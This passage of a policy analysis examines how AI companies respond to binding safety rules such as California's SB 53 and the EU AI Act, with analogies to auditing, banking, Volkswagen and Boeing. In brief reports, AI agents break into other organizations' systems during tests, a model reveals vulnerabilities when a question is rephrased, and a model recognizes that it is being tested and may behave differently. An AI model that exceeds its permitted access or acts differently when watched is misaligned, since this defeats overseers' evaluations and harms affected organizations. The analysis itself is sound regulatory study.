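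Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible, since SB 1047 restricted the use of dangerous models as well as their release. But it might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI would first have had to recognize that its test was dangerous.

### The case for disclosure law

SB 53's defenders do not claim that it makes models safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes it as a response to a dilemma. AI changes so fast that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law lets them start collecting evidence before they know what the right rules are. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the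 last, and recommends that California strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

Some of the people behind *Trust but Verify* have an interest in the answer. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 study that proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the state office that receives the incident reports. Ball has argued separately that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because legislators cannot keep up with the technology. That is a good reason to keep technical tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no minimum standard, since legislators could leave the details to an agency or an expert body.

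The law does make a false statement about catastrophic risk a violation in itself, which is an important change. Before 2026, a company that exaggerated its precautions risked mainly its reputation, unless a prosecutor could stretch a general law on deception to cover the claim. Published promises also help prosecutors who use other laws. In his lawsuit, Bonta compares what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what he says happened, which he could not do if the company had said nothing publicly.

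SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is stronger than its other provisions. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a company punishes an employee who warned of a catastrophic danger, the employee has to show only that the warning more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the warning. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

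This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents behaving strangely would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even so, insiders may be the best remedy for several of the gaps above, because they know which model is running, what the company meant by an unclear clause in its framework, and when it really discovered an incident.

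The weakest part of the case so far is the claim that disclosure gives regulators the information they need for stronger rules. In 2026 the information that influenced legislators came from Hugging Face, journalists, and companies that chose to speak. SB 53 contributed indirectly. Because its thresholds were in writing, a state official had to say publicly that the attack fell below them, and within two weeks OpenAI was asking for changes. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the chair of the responsible committee cannot tell, the law is not yet producing the evidence its defenders promise.

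#### What would count as success

The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual figures on critical safety incidents from January 1, 2027. A useful measure is the share of all known serious incidents that the state first learned of from a mandatory report. If the office had received two reports from the whole industry, that share would be at most 2.5 percent, given the 80 incidents that Bonta alleges at OpenAI alone. A share that low would mean that the law's thresholds excluded incidents legislators wanted to know about. Companies could still have obeyed the law, since most of the incidents probably fell below those thresholds. If California lowered the thresholds and the share rose, that would be good evidence for disclosure law.

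A court ruling on an ambiguous framework would be another sign, especially if other companies then rewrote theirs in plainer terms. The law is improving practice if the legally binding frameworks gain specific promises from year to year, and weakening it if they shrink toward the minimum while the real commitments move to voluntary documents. The most convincing evidence would be a company holding back a model because its published framework required it, with no accident forcing the decision.

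A count of zero incidents in the January figures would be the hardest result to interpret. It could mean that no serious incidents happened, that the definitions excluded those that did, or that companies failed to report them. Someone with access to the developers' internal incident logs could tell these explanations apart, but SB 53 doesn't give any outside auditor that access.

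## What AI companies have done when rules became binding

AI companies have a short record under SB 53 and several other binding rules. A company facing such a rule can comply fully, do the minimum, delay or withhold a product, contest the rule, or leave the market. The table gives dated examples of each response except leaving, which OpenAI raised as a possibility in Europe but did not do.

| Response | What the company did | Date |
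|---|---|---|
| Comply | OpenAI changed ChatGPT to end a block in Italy | April 2023 |
| Comply | Anthropic published a compliance framework before SB 53 took effect | December 2025 |
| Do the minimum, or less | xAI revised its safety framework without explaining the changes | By June 2026 |
| Delay or withhold | Google launched its chatbot Bard in the European Union two months late | July 2023 |
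| Delay or withhold | Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the European Union | July 2024 |
| Delay or withhold | ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom agents in China | July 2026 |
| Contest | Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice; xAI signed one chapter of three | July 2025 |
| Comply and contest | Anthropic disabled two models and lobbied against the order that led to it | June 2026 |
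| Threaten to leave | OpenAI said it might stop operating in Europe | May 2023 |

There are only a few cases of each response, most of the AI-specific rules are less than 18 months old, and companies supply most of the evidence about their own compliance. The cases are better evidence of what companies can do under pressure than of how often they do it.

### Safety frameworks under SB 53

The five biggest American developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, so the law probably affected what the frameworks contained more than whether the companies published them. The companies published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The institute also found that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement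 of who makes decisions.

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said much of its compliance framework came from practices it had followed for years.

A company can revise its framework without telling readers exactly what it changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. For each change that mattered, Zhu checked whether the company's own account of the revision showed which commitment had changed and in which direction. The last row of the table below is a new calculation from Zhu's counts.

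| Measure | Revisions before January 2026 | Revisions since |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that the company's account did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% | 72% |
| The same changes as a share of all changes, including new commitments | 57% | 41% |

Companies have added more commitments since SB 53 took effect, but they have not become more open about what they loosen. Most of the fall in the last row comes from Meta, which added 57 commitments in a single revision. Without Meta, the figure since January 2026 would be 52 percent. Zhu does not claim that the law caused any of these differences. Language models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand.

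Some of the lost detail would have made a framework easier to enforce. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for models that could accelerate AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. It changed the wording to acceleration from "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The vaguer wording would make it harder for a prosecutor to prove that the company had departed from its framework.

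xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. The latest, between December 2025 and June 2026, made 44 changes that mattered, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. SB 53 requires a justification for any material change, so if xAI relies on this document to comply, its silence looks like a violation. xAI could reply that it complies through a different document, or that the changes were not "material", a term the law does not define.

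Outsiders can check whether a justification is missing, so this is an easier case than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. If California does not act when a document is plainly missing, companies will reasonably conclude that it is unlikely to pursue breaches that are hard to prove.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Its compliance framework lists the changes made across four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework. This may have strengthened them, because California can fine Anthropic for breaking a promise in that framework. Zhu nevertheless counts such moves as weakenings, and Anthropic's announcement did not mention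 this one.

### The European Code of Practice

The Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed all three in the summer of 2025. Google signed but warned that the Code and the AI Act could slow Europe's development of AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms overreached. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

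xAI accepted the chapter that deals with catastrophic risk and rejected the one that deals with copyright. This choice makes commercial sense. Signing the safety chapter mostly committed xAI to assessments and documents, while rules on training data could expose it to claims from everyone whose work it had used.

Meta was still bound by the AI Act after refusing to sign. It kept more room to argue about what the Act requires, but gave up a simple way to show that it complies. Meta later added the 57 commitments to its own framework, so its refusal to sign was a poor predictor of what it would promise. These additions do not show that Meta changed how it tests or releases its models.

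### The Commission's first requests

The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models in the first year after they took effect. It held technical discussions with companies and collected information, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its powers to investigate and fine began on August 2, 2026.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information before the end of that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal discussions. The Commission did not name the recipients or say where they were based, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série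 d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

The missing summaries suggest that a legal duty without enforcement can work much like a voluntary promise. Some of the companies may have done nothing wrong, because providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. But the duty only requires a company to publish a summary, and more than 30 companies had neither published one nor discussed it with the regulator.

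Other developers often do little more than mention the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined English-language documentation on Hugging Face and found 1,394 model descriptions that referred to it. In 1,128 of them (81 percent), the reference was mostly a short statement of who was responsible for compliance, with no account of how anyone complied. Most models on the site do not come from frontier developers, so this is weak evidence about the largest companies.

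The Commission has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic harder since their agents broke into other organizations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said her officials had sent both companies further questions on November 6, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). They asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

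By this account, the European duty produced reports of incidents that fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting, but it still did not give the regulator a full picture. Virkkunen said one reason was that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both answered the European Commission's requests for information by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

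The companies can argue that the AI Act's research exemptions apply because the break-ins happened during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce risks covers development as well as use, which weakens the companies' argument. If the research exemptions covered such tests, the Act would not apply to some of the most dangerous things a developer does.

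Politics may also reduce the chance of a fine. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened Europe with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under its competition rules for digital markets. If the Commission expects a fine to bring tariffs, it has a reason to settle for less, and American developers benefit from the threat even if they didn't ask for help.

### Products that reached Europe late

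Google left the EU out in May 2023 when it expanded Bard to more than 180 countries and territories. Ireland's data protection regulator said in June that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after adding explanations and controls for users.

Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, in June 2024, when the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. It launched a limited version there in March 2025. In July 2024, Meta also said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

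A company may withhold a product because it cannot yet comply, or because it wants customers to blame the regulator. Its later behavior helps to distinguish the two. A company that could not comply should return once it has changed its product, while one that was bargaining should hold out until officials change the rule. Google returned with changes to Bard, and Meta returned with a reduced assistant. The Llama case is harder to interpret because Meta gave the models away, so it lost little direct revenue by withholding them and could use their absence to argue against European regulation.

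These delays arose mainly from privacy law, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. They show that European rules can delay an AI product by two to nine months, but they are little evidence of how the Act itself will affect releases.

Anthropic's Mythos also reached Europe late, but for a different reason. Anthropic restricted access to the model from its announcement in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. In May, Commission officials planned to ask the company to make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Next Web reports that the EU had sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June.

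The Commission therefore wanted a powerful model from a company it was about to regulate. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen later said that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers that system very dangerous. Both positions are reasonable, since defenders can use Mythos to repair their systems. But a regulator that needs access to a company's best model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

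### Orders to stop

#### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Its concerns included a recent data leak, the legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of age checks for users. OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately.

In April the authority listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It restored the service on April 28, four weeks after the block. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million for privacy violations in December 2024, almost 21 months after the order, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

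OpenAI obeyed the order within about a day but was still contesting the fine almost two years later. It complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, so four weeks without Italian customers cannot have cost it much in sales. The case is good evidence that a stop order works quickly, but weak evidence that a company will obey one when a lot of money is at stake.

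#### The United States and Anthropic

The US order of June 12, 2026 affected far more revenue. According to CSIS, it barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic went further than the order required and disabled both models for everyone for two to three weeks, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's citizenship and so no other safe way to comply.

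Anthropic took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If disabling the two models reduced its revenue by only 5 percent for 18 days, the order cost it roughly $115 million in sales, more than 100 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Anthropic bore this cost while it contested the order, including by sending senior technical staff to Washington that weekend.

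*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the order came about. According to press reports, researchers at Amazon found that they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and told the White House. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, argued that withdrawing such models hurts defenders as well as attackers.

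Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells competing models. It may simply have been worried by what it found. But if a government can stop a product overnight on the basis of a competitor's report, any company can use such a report to harm its rivals, unless officials check it carefully first.

#### China and custom agents

In China, companies acted before new rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on July 15, 2026. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that both companies were preparing to remove these agents. They kept the rest of their services. The rules have little to do with catastrophic risk, but the case shows that large companies can withdraw a product on time when they expect the authorities to enforce a deadline.

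### Why companies obey stop orders faster than they respond to fines

The main reason is that a stop order changes what a company gains by waiting. Suppose a product brings in $230 million in profit a month and the company needs a month and $10 million to fix it. If the company faces only a fine, it can keep selling the unrepaired product. Withdrawing it for repair would cost $240 million in lost profit and repair costs, so a purely profit-driven company will do so only if it expects to lose more by continuing to sell.

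After a stop order, the company loses the $230 million a month whether or not it repairs the product. The repair now costs only $10 million, and finishing it a day sooner brings back nearly $8 million. In the earlier condition, C ≤ p × F + M, the order removes the largest part of C.

Compliance with a stop order is also easier to check. A regulator can see within minutes whether a chatbot is still running, so the chance of detection, p, is close to 1. To impose a fine, the regulator must usually investigate, prove that the company broke a broadly worded duty, and defend its decision in court. The people who run the company may also face prison. American export-control law allows sentences of up to 20 years for anyone who willfully violates an order, while SB 53 provides only for civil penalties.

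Companies readily answer the Commission's requests for information for the same reason. The Commission sets a deadline and names specific documents in each request, and it can fine a company solely for refusing or giving misleading answers.

The comparison partly reflects how governments choose their tools. They tend to use stop orders when a company can comply by switching something off, and fines when compliance takes months of work. A stop order also works only on a company with something to lose in the country. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

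A company can also obey an order quickly without making its product safer. OpenAI had to fix specific problems before Italian officials lifted their block, so that order improved the product. The American order changed who could use Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic disputed that there was a serious flaw to fix. Orders like the American one may also discourage useful releases. David Linthicum, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

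### How well companies kept voluntary promises

The commitments that companies made to the Biden White House give a rough baseline for how they behave without penalties. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had made the commitments by 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

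| Company or group | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13.3% |

Companies did best where disclosure also helped them sell. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government that met the study's standard. The average score for protecting model weights is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section. The paper reports that 11 companies scored zero and none scored full marks, so the average could not have exceeded 20.8 percent and the lower figure must be right.

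These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security could score zero if it kept its measures secret, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full disclosure could weaken security. Some promises were so vague that almost any effort counted. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect.

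SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, so it should raise scores of this kind among the companies it covers, even if none of them improves its security. The law also applies mainly to companies that were already among the best at disclosure. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

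A fair test of binding rules would compare the same practices in the same companies before and after the rules took effect. The White House study stops a year before SB 53 took effect, and Zhu's study covers changes in wording rather than conduct. Neither can show whether legally requiring companies to disclose how they handle dangerous models has made them more careful with those models.

### Threats to leave

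Sam Altman told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since signed the whole Code of Practice and answered the Commission's questions.

Threats to leave a large market are hard to believe because the profit a company makes there usually exceeds the cost of staying. A large developer whose European profit exceeds 3 percent of its worldwide turnover would do better to stay and pay the AI Act's maximum fine every year than to leave. This calculation omits the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model, which could eliminate the European profit even if the company stayed.

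The same threat is more believable in a smaller market. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that the United Kingdom lacks the EU's power to shape markets and the United States' direct influence over AI companies. British governments have preferred to regulate the use of AI through existing regulators. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. Companies have therefore faced no binding British rule on frontier development.

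British politicians who worry about driving AI companies away need to distinguish between a developer that stops selling in Britain, and so loses its British customers, and one that moves its researchers abroad but keeps selling to those customers. Moving the researchers would help a developer avoid a rule that covers only work done in Britain, but not one that covers every model sold there. A government that fears losing laboratories can therefore weaken the threat to move them by basing its rules on where models are sold, as the EU does when it regulates any developer that puts a model on the European market.

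OpenAI similarly warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can know whether they would have left. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their headquarters in San Francisco under SB 53, but complying with that law costs them too little to show whether a more expensive one would drive engineers away.

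## What audits, banking, cars and privacy law show

AI companies have not yet had to obey a safety law that costs them much, so their record alone cannot show how they would respond to one. Companies in older industries have faced similarly designed rules for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Who pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both let AI developers pay the evaluators who judge them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative on factories in Gujarat, India.

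Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor, who takes readings in three seasons and sends a report to the state regulator. The state can strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping readings and making up numbers.

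The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 50 percent more than the least accurate ones.

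Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 41 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors paid by the factories falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors.

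Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings account for some of it, and capping the most extreme 1 percent lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. Factories slightly over a limit received a closure warning or had their power cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for factories at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed a factory's behavior if it had reason to fear the regulator's response.

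The experiment favors the common fund and random assignment that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 over the developer-paid evaluators in its later draft. But the researchers tested their changes as a package and could not separate the effects. A common fund without repeat tests might achieve little, because an evaluator could take the money and still do careless work.

Repeat tests would also be harder to run on AI than on wastewater, where two laboratories should get the same number from the same sample. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator could reward conventional opinions instead of accurate ones. Repeat tests would work better on narrower questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised on the model it released.

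Gujarat's regulator also had more power than any American AI regulator has. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories in the study.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Under a safety framework, an AI company estimates how dangerous its model is, and that estimate determines which safeguards it must pay for. Large banks have a similar arrangement. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold against the loan. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and banks generally prefer to hold less of it.

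*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied business loans from 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of the banks adopted the new approach, but they made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years capital depended on these banks' estimates for some of their loans but not for others.

When two banks lent to the same company, both had to estimate the chance that it would default within a year. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. In every year from 2008 to 2012, borrowers in those groups of loans also defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

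The banks charged higher interest on these loans, so they probably knew that the loans were riskier than their estimates implied. The estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates.

Even so, Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. A bank's estimate for an existing borrower did not fall when the loan moved to the new system. The errors were larger for loans issued after the rule took effect, so the models seem to have become less reliable once money depended on them. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so a supervisor could hardly tell a biased choice from a reasonable one. The bias appeared even though supervisors had approved every model in advance.

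This is the best evidence for worrying about frameworks in which the developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. Holden Karnofsky described similar pressure under Anthropic's old rules. The EU's Code of Practice may be vulnerable too, since signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Biased risk estimates are probably harder to detect in AI than in banking. Researchers could detect the banks' bias because hundreds of borrowers default every year. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the statutes define, so a developer could underestimate that risk for years without any losses that would reveal the error. A regulator could still adapt the comparison between banks by asking evaluators with nothing at stake to rate the same models as the developer, then checking whether the developer's risk ratings are consistently lower.

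The rule also favored big banks. Those that adopted their own models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that did not. A law that rewards elaborate self-assessment could likewise help the largest AI developers, which can afford the most staff to do it.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, partly from the movement of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

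Outsiders found the problem by testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. The engineers reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. California's air regulator investigated, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after California and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

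In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

Fines of this size had not deterred Volkswagen, probably because it did not expect to be caught. At an assumed $500 a car, legal pollution controls would have cost $295 million in all. With penalties of $4.3 billion, Volkswagen would have expected to lose money by cheating if it had put the chance of discovery above about 7 percent.

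Carmakers also widened the gap between test and road emissions without such software. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new European cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 42 percent more in 2015. It attributed much of the widening to carmakers' growing use of loopholes in the test procedure, such as preparing cars specially for the test.

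AI rules that rely on known tests encourage both kinds of behavior. A developer could train a model to do well on a published test of honesty, such as the one xAI used for its 50 percent limit, without making the model more honest elsewhere. A model may also detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did, without anyone programming it to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. A developer could therefore publish misleadingly reassuring results in good faith.

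Regulators had an easy remedy for cars because anyone with the right equipment can measure exhaust on a public road. The nearest equivalent for AI is monitoring how models behave in real use, but most of that data belongs to the developer or its customers. Monitoring also works poorly for the rarest dangers, which may not appear until they cause harm.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf, as it did for Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

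Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The House Transportation Committee concluded in its 2020 final report that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that delegation had created conflicts of interest. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

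The committee also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. This gave Boeing a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition to an existing system.

Self-certification under Google's proposed Federal AI Regulation Organization would give developers a similar conflict of interest. But delegation can work. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, during which American air travel became extremely safe. It could rely on them partly because it had its own engineers, detailed technical standards and the power to ground aircraft. A new AI regulator that delegated certification before it had such resources would be in a weaker position than the FAA was when it certified the MAX.

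The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing far more than the criminal case did. The plane did not carry American passengers for about 20 months, and Boeing put the cost at roughly $20 billion. The criminal penalty in its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department was $243.6 million. But the FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash, and an AI regulator might not be able to act after a first disaster.

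### What European privacy law cost

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is the usual example of a digital rule that drove companies out of a market. Economists have found that it had large effects soon after it began.

Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for their 2022 paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They estimated that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The researchers were more concerned about the apps that were never launched, because some would have become popular.

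Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration*. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers the sites used had returned to its earlier level.

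Investment also suffered at first. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the regulation reduced the number of weekly venture capital deals in the EU by about 18 percent relative to the United States. Their data ended within months of the start date, when investors knew little about how officials would enforce the rules.

These studies are weak evidence that frontier developers would leave a regulated market. The privacy regulation applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including an app with one programmer, but the heaviest duties in the American AI laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The largest technology companies stayed in Europe after the privacy regulation took effect in 2018.

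The studies are better evidence about where to set a threshold. If a legislature extended audits to every company that adapts or sells an AI model, many small companies might leave the market and their customers might move to the largest developers. A supporter of the privacy regulation could fairly object that the three studies focus on its commercial costs. An app that closed because it could not operate without collecting data improperly may be a success for the law.

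### Do inspections and fines change conduct?

American environmental law has a much longer record of enforcement. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (2007), a review for the EPA, the economist Jay Shimshack found that inspections and penalties consistently improved the later conduct of the plants that received them. In one early study of 77 pulp and paper mills, an inspection reduced a major water pollutant by as much as 20 percent in the following quarter.

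Enforcement also changed conduct at plants that had not been fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the next year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. The reduction shrank to 27 percent in the second year. Notices of violation without a fine had little effect.

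Managers' accounts help explain this. In a survey of 233 companies that Shimshack describes, 89 percent of respondents could recall a penalty against another company, though often not the amount, and 63 percent had taken some environmental action after hearing of one. The researchers concluded that a fine works less by frightening other companies than by reminding them to check their own compliance.

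The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) summarizes research showing that some plants already within the legal pollution limit cut their emissions further after a nearby plant paid a fine. Their operators may want a safety margin, since an accident can push emissions over the limit.

Raising maximum fines seems to deter violations less than imposing fines does. A study of 8,411 facilities, cited in Shimshack's review, found that when a rule change raised the potential penalties for hazardous waste violations 10 to 20 times, a plant's chance of breaking the rules fell by about 15 percent. The comparison is rough because the evidence on maximum fines and imposed fines comes from different industries and methods, but it suggests that raising California's $1 million maximum to $10 million would achieve little if developers still expected nobody to impose it.

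Fines are often a small part of what enforcement costs a company. The Regulatory Review reports that EPA enforcement in fiscal year 2011 brought $168 million in fines but required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than 100 times as much. SB 53 provides for civil penalties but gives the state no comparable power to make a developer install better safeguards.

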